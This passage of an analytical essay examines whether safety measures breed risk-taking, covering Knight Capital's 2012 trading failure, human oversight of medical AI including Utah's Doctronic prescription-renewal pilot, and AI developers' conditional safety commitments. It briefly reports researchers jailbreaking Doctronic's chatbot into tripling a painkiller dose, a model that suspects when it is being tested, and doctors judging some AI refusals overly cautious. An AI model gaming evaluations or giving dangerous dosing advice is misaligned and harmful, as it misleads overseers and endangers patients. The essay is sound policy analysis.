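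The thresholds also create an odd incentive, because a larger error can cost the firm less than a smaller one. If the firm pays $31 a share, only 3.3% too much, the trade stands and the firm loses $100,000. If it pays $33, the trade may be cancelled, leaving the firm with no loss. An ordinary deductible would leave the firm to pay part of every large loss.

*Statement No. 345*, a policy statement hosted by the Wharton School, objects to cancelling trades mainly because it can hurt the other party. Suppose a trader bought shares at $15 during a crash and sold them at $30. If an exchange cancels only the purchase, she has sold shares she does not own and must buy replacements at perhaps $40. Her profit of $15 a share becomes a loss of $10. Traders who fear this may stop buying in a crash, when the market most needs buyers. The statement recommends rules that block bad trades before they happen.

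The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 showed how large this backstop could be. After a big sale of stock-index futures on an already bad day, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000, because market makers had posted absurd prices that they never expected anyone to accept. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Each cancelled trade was at a price more than 60% away from the security's price at 2.40 pm.

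An investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 therefore got it back, while one who had sold it for $17 did not. More than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their earlier price, so cancellation affected only a tiny part of the market. The episode is evidence of how much protection traders received, but not of whether expecting it had made them less careful.

FINRA's authority does not extend to trades by hackers who break into accounts, and in *11891. General* FINRA tells member firms to review their own controls against such break-ins.

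### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American market regulator, adopted the market access rule. It requires brokers to block mistaken orders, and orders that exceed preset financial limits, before they reach the market. Each year a broker's chief executive must certify that its controls comply. In March 2012 the chief executive of Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, signed a certificate that the SEC later found defective. It stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls actually complied. Less than five months later, those controls failed. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened:

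1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function.
2. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The software reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
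3. On 1 August, starting at about 8.01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
4. The market opened at 9.30. Seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which sent order after order with nothing to stop it.
5. Staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven good servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

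Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It was left with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had mistakenly sold another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Trade cancellation did not save Knight. A rule for cancelling trades at extreme prices helps little when software trades enormous amounts at fairly ordinary prices. The SEC counted 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10% and Knight did more than half of the trading.

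Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule. Its trading loss was about 38 times larger than the settlement, so Knight already had a strong financial reason to prevent the failure, and moral hazard does not convincingly explain it.

False assurance fits Knight's case better than the idea that required controls emboldened the firm. In 2011 Knight's compliance staff decided that its controls satisfied the new rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the system that sent out orders went wrong. The chief executive and eight senior employees who signed supporting statements all believed that Knight complied. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after mistakenly trading on test data. It fixed that problem but did not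 review its other systems.

Still, the SEC's findings do not show that the certificate made Knight trade faster or install software it would otherwise have held back. Competition is enough to explain the hurry. The SEC had approved the exchange's new programme on 3 July, leaving brokers less than a month to prepare.

### Do the required controls work?

Simple controls would very probably have prevented the disaster or made it much smaller. The SEC thought that having a second person check the installation could have averted it, and that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the fault. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit did not stop orders automatically. At the average pace that morning, Knight was adding about $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second, so an automatic limit could have stopped the orders almost at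 once. Instead, staff had to watch a screen that did not display the limits and that lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight's experience is a good reason to want such controls, but one failure at a firm that lacked them cannot show whether the market access rule reduced failures across the industry. FINRA's *Market Access Controls* reports that some firms still fall short on preset financial limits, tracking their total exposure and blocking mistaken orders. Those were among Knight's main weaknesses, so requiring controls does not guarantee that firms will have good ones.

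Checks take time, which is a particular problem for firms that compete on speed. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago warned that some brokers might loosen their checks to send orders faster. Others did no checks of their own and relied on the exchange's, although some exchanges' checks might not stop a mistaken order before somebody had accepted it. This is a form of risk compensation between firms, in which a broker takes less care because the exchange seems to be checking orders. Two layers of checks then provide less protection than they appear to, and possibly no more than one.

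The SEC, FINRA and the Chicago Fed describe controls and their gaps, but none measures whether firms traded faster or more aggressively because they had controls. The argument that controls embolden automated trading firms therefore rests on plausible incentives, whereas the argument about banks rests on measured changes in behaviour.

AI agents that trade for customers would make the question more pressing. Bloomberg Law explains that the market access rule covers customers who direct their own trading through a broker, and that it applies to mistaken orders caused by computer malfunction as well as human error. A broker would therefore still have to check orders placed by a customer's AI agent. But this duty does not determine who loses money on a bad trade. If the trade stands, the customer bears the loss unless the broker has to compensate her. If an exchange cancels the trade, the person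 on the other side loses what he had gained.

### Separating boldness from ordinary growth

Automated trading was already growing before the market access rule, so faster trading afterwards would not show that the rule had emboldened anyone. Researchers could instead compare brokers that already had strong automatic checks in 2010 with brokers that had to add them. Brokers had to meet some requirements by July 2011 and others by the end of November. If the second group's trading sped up relative to the first only after its new checks were running, that would suggest emboldening. If trading grew at the same rate in both groups, the existing trend would be the better explanation.

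Trading volume alone might be misleading, because new checks can slow orders down even while managers become bolder about what they launch. Researchers would also need to know how often each broker installed new software, how long it tested the software, and how high it set its limits. They should count both the mistakes the checks caught and those that reached the market, since disasters like Knight's are too rare to compare. They should also measure losses to other traders, because a broker's own losses could fall simply because exchanges were cancelling more of its bad trades.

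The cancellation thresholds offer another test. For the trades that CertFuel describes, FINRA may cancel a trade in a share priced at $24.90 only if the trade is more than 10% away from the reference price, but for a share at $25.10 the threshold is 5%. If the prospect of cancellation makes firms careless, mistakes between 5% and 10% should be more common just above $25 than just below it. Researchers would have to count every mistaken order, not just the cancelled trades, because the lower threshold leads to more cancellations above $25 even if firms are equally careful. The test would also miss carelessness that affects all shares alike, such as skipping a second check on software, as Knight did.

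## Medicine and public services: does human oversight catch errors or only permit automation?

Knight Capital's staff were at their screens when its software failed, but their attempt to fix it made the failure worse. Courts, welfare offices and hospitals also rely on people to catch a machine's mistakes, and many laws allow automation only if someone is there to do so. If those people catch few mistakes, these laws permit automation without making it much safer.

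### Green's argument

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies on how officials should oversee algorithms, such as the risk scores that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws and eight were guidance. The other ten concerned two disputed kinds of American risk score, one for criminal courts and one for child-protection cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

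Twenty of the laws restrict "solely" automated decisions. An agency may be able to satisfy such a law by having an official approve every output, even if the official never disagrees. Other policies require more. Washington State, for example, lets agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

Green's argument has four steps:

1. The policies assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong and correct it.
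2. Most research finds that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The promise of oversight still answers the public's objections, so agencies adopt algorithms they should have rejected.
4. When an algorithm fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

The third step, a claim about legitimation, has the least evidence. A survey of policies cannot show what agencies would have done without them. Some might have given up the algorithm, and others might have used it without any check.

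The second step also doesn't rule out that an unreliable checker could be useful. Suppose a machine is wrong in 4% of cases, and a reviewer catches half of those errors but creates new ones by overruling some correct outputs.

| Machine's error rate | Correct outputs wrongly overruled | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 2.96% |
| 4% | 3% | 4.88% |
| 0.4% | 1% | 1.20% |

In the first row, the reviewer helps despite missing half the errors. In the last, the same reviewer triples the error rate, because the machine makes few errors to catch and many correct decisions to spoil. A reviewer who was worth having when a system was new can therefore become a liability as it improves. (The two kinds of error may not be equally serious. Delaying a cholesterol pill by a day matters less than renewing a drug that is causing internal bleeding.)

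Green would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it won approval. Oversight would not make it acceptable to use an algorithm that violates basic rights or is badly suited to the task.

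This is a sensible demand, and agencies could often meet it by giving officials past cases with known errors and counting how many they catch. But applying it only to the machine would be unfair. Supporters of faster adoption point out that if the officials who now decide alone make more mistakes, a long approval process also harms people.

### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. It is unfair to the operator, and it adds to moral hazard because the firm has less to lose.

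One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators reasonably took this to mean the valve was shut. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had acted on the information the designers gave them. Elish also discusses automated cars, whose supervisors may have to take over after long periods with nothing to do.

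The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warned in its 2025 paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* that common assumptions about human oversight are too optimistic. Oversight achieves little unless the person responsible understands the system's output, has time to consider it and has the authority to reject it. A welfare officer who must clear 100 cases a day and explain every disagreement to a manager can formally overrule the system, but will probably do so very rarely.

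### Doctors with wrong advice

Medicine offers some of the best tests of human oversight, because researchers can give doctors advice that they know to be wrong.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

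*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study of 457 American clinicians. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were correct about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Highlighting areas on an X-ray to explain the biased model's reasoning did not clearly help.

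Training may not solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, to two groups. Both groups could consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases, but for one group the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of them. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, while the other group scored 85%.

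These studies leave little doubt that wrong advice can make doctors worse. They are weaker evidence on whether AI advice does harm overall, because the researchers had the AI err far more often than a good product should. On Jabbour's figures, about a fifth of the advice would have to be bad to cancel the benefit of the good advice. But the studies do undermine the argument that a flawed system is acceptable because a doctor will check it. In Jabbour's study, clinicians did worse with the biased model than with no model, so their checking did not remove all the harm the model introduced.

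### Oversight that works

The Swedish MASAI trial is good evidence that people and machines can divide the work safely. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to a system in which AI first scored each scan's risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas.

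This reduced the number of readings by 44% and found more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0). The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, addressed the concern that the extra cancers might have been harmless. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the readers missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). The share of healthy women who were correctly cleared was the same in both groups.

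The trial compared whole systems, so it does not prove that radiologists are good at catching the AI's errors. That is the more useful comparison for a hospital deciding whether to adopt such a system. It comes close to what Green asks for, because researchers tested the AI and its human supervisors together, on real patients, against existing practice. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so the result does not support removing people altogether.

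In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised an earlier product, IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepted liability for the system's errors and took out malpractice insurance. But the FDA based its authorisation on a trial with 900 patients at ten clinics, in which the system detected 87% of cases that needed referral and correctly cleared 91% of the other patients. The regulator therefore had evidence of accuracy and did not have to rely on the maker's promise to pay for errors.

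Several precautions might make individual checks more reliable. Doctors could record their own opinion before seeing the machine's, which would stop its answer from anchoring theirs but use up much of the time that automation saves. A hospital could slip known errors into the queue to measure how many its reviewers catch. It could also stop counting disagreements with the machine against a reviewer's productivity.

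### Does liability make doctors follow the machine?

A doctor who worries about being sued has to consider how a jury would see a disagreement with the AI. In a randomised study published in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
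|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

Participants judged the radiologist much more harshly for overruling a correct AI warning, but they were not clearly more lenient when the AI had made the same mistake. This would push a cautious doctor to follow the AI's alarms, even if most were false. Participants were more lenient, especially about the brain bleed, when told how often the AI raised false alarms, so courts could reduce this pressure by hearing that evidence.

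An earlier experiment with 2,000 adults, by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), varied the treatment that the AI recommended. Participants blamed doctors less for accepting advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give unusual care did not protect doctors in the same way. Both experiments suggest that fear of liability more often encourages doctors to follow AI than to ignore it. However, they measured the opinions of people reading short descriptions and did not observe real juries or how doctors respond.

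Patients can also sue developers. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2024) describes *Lowe v. Cerner*, in which patients claimed that a confusing screen had led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. The court upheld the claim. If more such cases succeed, developers will have a stronger reason to fix a confusing design before a doctor is blamed for it. Some malpractice insurers are also adding special cover for practices that rely heavily on AI, according to an executive at the American insurer The Doctors Company (Medical Economics, *AI on Trial*, 2025).

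### How Utah approved an AI prescriber

Utah officials and Doctronic have promised to reduce human review as evidence accumulates. In *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk*, Doctronic writes, "We'll earn the right to operate fully autonomously by proving that we should."

The pilot went live in mid-December under an agreement that both sides signed in October 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). A patient proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The system compares this with a national record of prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in health. It can renew a prescription for up to 90 days, but cannot start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that patients pay $4. The pilot covered about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, birth control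 and blood thinners.

The state had to set aside some of its rules to allow this. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), regulators promised not to treat the renewals as unlicensed practice or to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled. Patients kept their right to sue, and Doctronic agreed to cover any claims against the two state agencies that signed. The FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

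The agreement set out three phases:

| Phase | Human review in the original agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, for the first 250 patients |
| 2 | A doctor checks each renewal afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients |
| 3 | Doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month |

At the launch, news outlets reported a rule requiring 250 reviewed renewals in every class of drug. The signed text was much less strict, but the state later adopted the reported rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances only after 250 renewals within that group and the office's approval. The original list sorts the drugs into at least nine classes. If the groups match those classes, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals before the last group advances.

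However, review in the second phase may have become weaker. In April the state still said that a doctor would review cases soon after the AI had issued the prescription, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* later reported that the company would sample 10% of cases in that phase. Sampling can easily miss a rare error. If the AI makes one dangerous mistake per 2,000 renewals, it will make about five in 10,000, and a 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including any of them. Even if the sample includes one, the patient may already have taken the drug by the time a doctor reviews it.

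### The medical board objects

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's suspension, dated 20 April 2026, not March as Perrone reported. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, since a patient who keeps refilling a drug without an assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. Perrone reports that the five AI specialists who oversaw the programme included no doctors, although the state says medical professionals reviewed it before launch.

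Security was also in doubt. A little over a month earlier, researchers had announced that they tricked Doctronic's system into tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). They had used the company's public chatbot, but the Utah system has some separate safeguards, which the state's own review found greatly reduced the danger to ordinary users.

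The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026), citing the doctors' review of every renewal. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, backed the board in May. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

### The first results

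The state published results from the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor, for reasons such as a need for new laboratory tests, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. For every 100 renewals that the AI recommended, the results were roughly:

- The first doctor approved 91 and wanted more information about nine.
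- A second doctor looked at those nine and thought that six were fine as they stood.
- Neither doctor was ready to approve the other three.

Without human review, therefore, about 30 of every 1,000 renewals that the AI recommended would have gone to a pharmacy even though two doctors had doubts about them. Most of these were probably not dangerous, since the company rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst in the disagreements it had analysed by the spring. Doctors thought that 31% of the AI's refusals to renew were overly cautious.

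The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the board, notes that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging but limited evidence of safety, because the reviewers worked for Doctronic and the sample was small. They also judged whether each renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had collected. If the AI never asks about a new symptom, the doctor may have no reason to suspect it. The mammography experiment also showed that people who see a machine's answer first tend to agree with it, so a high agreement rate could reflect a good AI or an uncritical reviewer.

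Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases where doctors had called it overly cautious. His colleague Matt Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe. Both changes might help patients, but they would make the early results a poorer guide to the system in use, and a version that approves more borderline cases would need new checks.

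### The state tightens the terms

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record before renewing a prescription. The office recommended encouraging patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, but letting them decline. It argued that a strict requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor, about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate, and that many ordinary renewals also happen without a full record.

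The comparison with existing practice is fair, but the memorandum concedes that it is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Past test results also matter most in long-term illness. The office replied that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposed requiring recent laboratory results for four drugs still on the list, three that prevent blood clots and one for blood pressure.

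The office's other proposals were stricter. Patients on the clot-preventing drugs would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a doctor after about 90 days and have a doctor's review twice a year after that. Long-term users of prednisone, a steroid, would see a doctor after 60 days. The office also proposed dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, which the state has since removed.

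The memorandum also found a serious problem with liability. Doctronic had advertised its malpractice policy, but its terms of service said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 a renewal, a seriously injured patient could have recovered at most $200. A court might have refused to enforce these terms. Otherwise, the insurer would have had almost nothing to pay, because liability insurance covers only what the policyholder owes. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. It now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

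### Safety and approval

The safeguards in Utah did different amounts of work for patients and for the company.

| Safeguard | What it did for safety | What it did for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' review | Held back some doubtful renewals in phase 1 | Gave the state its reason not to suspend the pilot, and produces the agreement rates needed for phase 2 |
| Malpractice insurance | Could pay injured patients, if the terms of service let them claim; its effect on errors is unknown | Became a condition of joining, unless a company insures itself |
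| Limits on the drug list | Kept out controlled substances and some other risky drugs | Helped the state argue that full medical records were not essential |
| A doctor's name on each renewal | Gives pharmacists and patients an accountable person | Makes an AI's decision look like an ordinary prescription |

Insurance probably mattered less to the original approval than the publicity suggested. The 2025 agreement requires the company to have enough financial resources, but does not require malpractice cover. The insurer could still have made the system safer, for example by charging more when doctors found more errors, but this would appear only in the policy's terms.

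The state's FAQ says that every renewal has an accountable practitioner and that licensing standards are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the agreement's promise not to discipline doctors who merely lend their names. The promise partly eases Elish's problem by protecting doctors from some blame for decisions they did not make, which seems fair. But it also means that the doctor's signature protects patients less than it appears to, especially after phase 1, when the doctor may never have seen the case.

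Utah gives qualified support to Green's claim about legitimation. Officials defended the pilot by pointing to a check that they intend to reduce, and the check made it easier to start a programme that would otherwise have been illegal. But the state also kept scrutinising the pilot. It raised the number of reviewed renewals, removed drugs, challenged the company's terms and began an independent evaluation after Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the lack of one. The agreement also forbids Doctronic to use the deal in advertising without permission. Many of these improvements came after outsiders complained, so public criticism may have protected patients as much as the original safeguards did.

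### From one pilot to many

Legion Health and August AI soon also received permission to renew prescriptions, Legion for psychiatric drugs. Two other pilots go beyond renewals. Nolla Health's AI is allowed to diagnose and treat mild acne, and Expect Fitness's is allowed to assess patients and deliver physical therapy exercises. The state asked the medical board to help it evaluate about 40 more proposals. Doctronic has also held talks with Arizona and Wyoming.

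Mello warned about this growth, but Doctronic's safeguards did not necessarily cause it. Companies were already eager to sell medical AI, and Utah had created its programme for waiving rules in 2024. The later pilots also face more demanding reviews, which involve a working group from the medical board and, for new proposals, outside technical evaluators.

In the summer of 2026, doctors were still checking every Doctronic renewal. The agreement's first term ended in October, and the pilot could continue after that only with an extension. The state may grant up to two 12-month extensions, but moving any group of drugs to phase 2 requires a separate decision. Full autonomy is therefore still a plan. The strongest test of the state's caution will be whether it waits for the independent evaluation before reducing the doctors' role.

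### What the pilot would have to publish

The agreement requires Doctronic to report approvals, refusals, agreement rates, complaints and any harm "of which Participant becomes aware". It could miss many harms, because a patient who has a serious bleed will go to a hospital and may never tell the company that renewed the blood thinner. Later phases add patient satisfaction and speed, which are weak evidence of safety.

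To find out whether the AI is safer than ordinary care, the state would need to follow patients through pharmacy, hospital and insurance records and compare them with similar patients who renewed in the usual way. For each group of drugs, it should publish:

- How many patients went without their medication, and for how long.
- How many had an emergency visit, hospital stay or death that the drug, or the lack of it, might explain.
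- How many missed a blood test or check-up that they would normally have had.
- How many renewals independent doctors judged unsafe, after examining the patient's full record without seeing the AI's recommendation.
- How many deliberately planted errors the company's own reviewers caught.
- How many patients would otherwise have seen a doctor, and how many would have gone without.

The numbers would have to be much larger than 250. If 0.5% of patients normally had a serious problem within a few months, researchers would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 1%. Results for phases 1 and 2 should also appear separately, because good outcomes while doctors check every renewal are evidence for the AI and the doctors together. The state will need to know how safe renewals are once doctors no longer check every one.

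## AI developers: do safety commitments and liability shields speed risky releases?

Utah promised to let Doctronic's AI work with less supervision once the evidence was good enough. Leading AI developers make similar promises about their most capable models, but usually the company itself decides whether its evidence is good enough.

These conditional commitments mostly work the same way. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model has the capability, the company may release it only once certain safeguards are in place.

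Whether the commitment lowers risk depends on what the company would have done without it. Suppose 10,000 people try to misuse a model for a serious crime, and the safeguards stop 95% of them, so 500 succeed. The commitment prevented 9,500 crimes if the company would otherwise have released the model without safeguards, but it helped cause 500 if the company would otherwise not have released it.

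### How the conditions have changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the promise to pause even if its rivals did not.

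OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023) allowed the company to deploy a model only if the risk left after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version requires a model with "High" capability to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment and judges that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk.

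Since 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has required a company body to approve a written safety case before general release of a model that reaches a critical capability level. The February 2025 version added that the company's adoption of these protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Developers have a reasonable argument for exceptions that let them relax safety commitments when rivals cut corners. If a careful company stops and a careless one does not, the public still faces the careless company's model, and the careful company loses its influence. Critics can reply that commitments with these exceptions protect the public least when competition is fiercest. Both could be right, because an exception may make sense for each company and still leave the public with weaker safeguards across the industry.

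### One model in two versions

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released a single model as two products, which it described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is generally available. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

This is good evidence that a developer will narrow a release. Anthropic could have sold the less restricted version to the general public but did not. But the safeguards on Fable also let Anthropic offer one of the world's most capable models to everyone. If Anthropic would otherwise have given the model only to approved researchers, the safeguards greatly increased its use.

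OpenAI has also limited releases. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, OpenAI's Daybreak programme gave different users different levels of access to its most advanced models for cybersecurity, much as Anthropic's Project Glasswing had done with an earlier Mythos model. A company might restrict a model because of its safety commitments, but it might also do so because it is short of computing power or worried about how the government will react.

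The federal government has at least once overridden Anthropic's judgement that a model was ready for release. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) records that the government suspended Mythos 5 in June, after its launch.

Safeguards also depend on reliable tests. Help Net Security reported in November that Mythos 5.2 had more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models had, and that Anthropic thought this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it detects a test could meet the conditions for release without being safe.

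### Limits that safeguards can lift

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could exceed each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

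Their proposal resembles the legal cap on capability that would stop a developer from using its safety gains to take extra risk, except that their cap would rise as safeguards improve. Unlike company frameworks, it would apply to several developers at once. How much it restrained them would depend on who decided whether the safeguards were adequate. If each company judged its own, the limit might do little more than set the timing of the next release.

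The limit also needs a measure that companies cannot easily game. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also warned that a perplexity limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A developer could then make a model more capable without reaching the limit, just as the Tesla drivers passed their cars' attention checks by nudging the wheel.

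### How rivals respond to safer technology

In the model with one developer, safety work could backfire by making a cautious developer bolder. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds a rival. Two states race to use a powerful technology, and in each period either can wait and learn more or use it now. A state that uses it now can choose a more capable version, which raises its chance of winning but also the chance of a disaster that harms both states.

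Invented figures for one of the two rivals illustrate the main mechanism. The rival loses 100 units in a disaster. Its cautious version has a 50% chance of winning and a 2% chance of disaster, while its bold version has a 70% chance of winning. If winning is worth 30 units more than losing, the bold version's extra 20 percentage points are worth 6 units. If the rivals are bitter enemies and winning is worth 60 units more than losing, those points are worth 12 units.

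| Chance of disaster with the bold version | Mild rivals choose | Resulting risk | Bitter rivals choose | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | Cautious | 2% | Bold | 12% |
| 7% | Bold | 7% | Bold | 7% |
| 1% | Bold | 1% | Bold | 1% |

When safety research cuts the chance of disaster from the riskier version of an AI system from 12% to 7%, developers in a mild rivalry switch to that version, and their risk rises from 2% to 7%. Developers in a bitter rivalry were already using it, so their risk falls from 12% to 7%. Once both groups use the riskier version, further safety research lowers the risk for both.

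Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model. Greater enmity never makes a disaster less likely, but it makes safety research more likely to reduce the risk, because bitter rivals have less caution left to give up. They also find that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. When hostility is high, a trailing rival that is still fairly capable may cut corners to catch up, and it becomes less reckless once it draws level.

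These results assume that both sides understand the risk and that extra capability always makes winning more likely. Competing companies probably fit the mild case better than hostile states do, since a company can lose a race and still make money. But if the companies already release nearly everything they can, they resemble the bitter rivals in the table, and safety research should help.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* looks at a different choice. There, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) let competing developers divide computing power between performance and safety. If a developer multiplies both amounts by *c*, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by

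**c^(α − θβ)**

where *α* is how quickly safety improves with the computing power spent on it, *β* is the same for performance, and *θ* is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Take *α* = *β* = 0.5 and *θ* = 1.5. If cheaper chips let the developer spend four times as much on both, its odds are multiplied by 0.71. A developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster would then have an 86% chance. With *θ* = 0.5, the chance would rise to about 93%.

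All of these conclusions depend on *θ*, which nobody has measured for the most advanced AI models. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer loses an amount *d* if a disaster happens. A liability shield would reduce *d*, so developers would spend more of their budget on performance. Jensen and colleagues do not test a shield, so this is only an inference from the payoffs in their model.

### Why a weak rule can lower safety

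A safety rule may also backfire if it applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a field such as medicine. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. The regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The developer then does some safety work, and the specialist adds to it.

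In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table assumes the companies split the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist: 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
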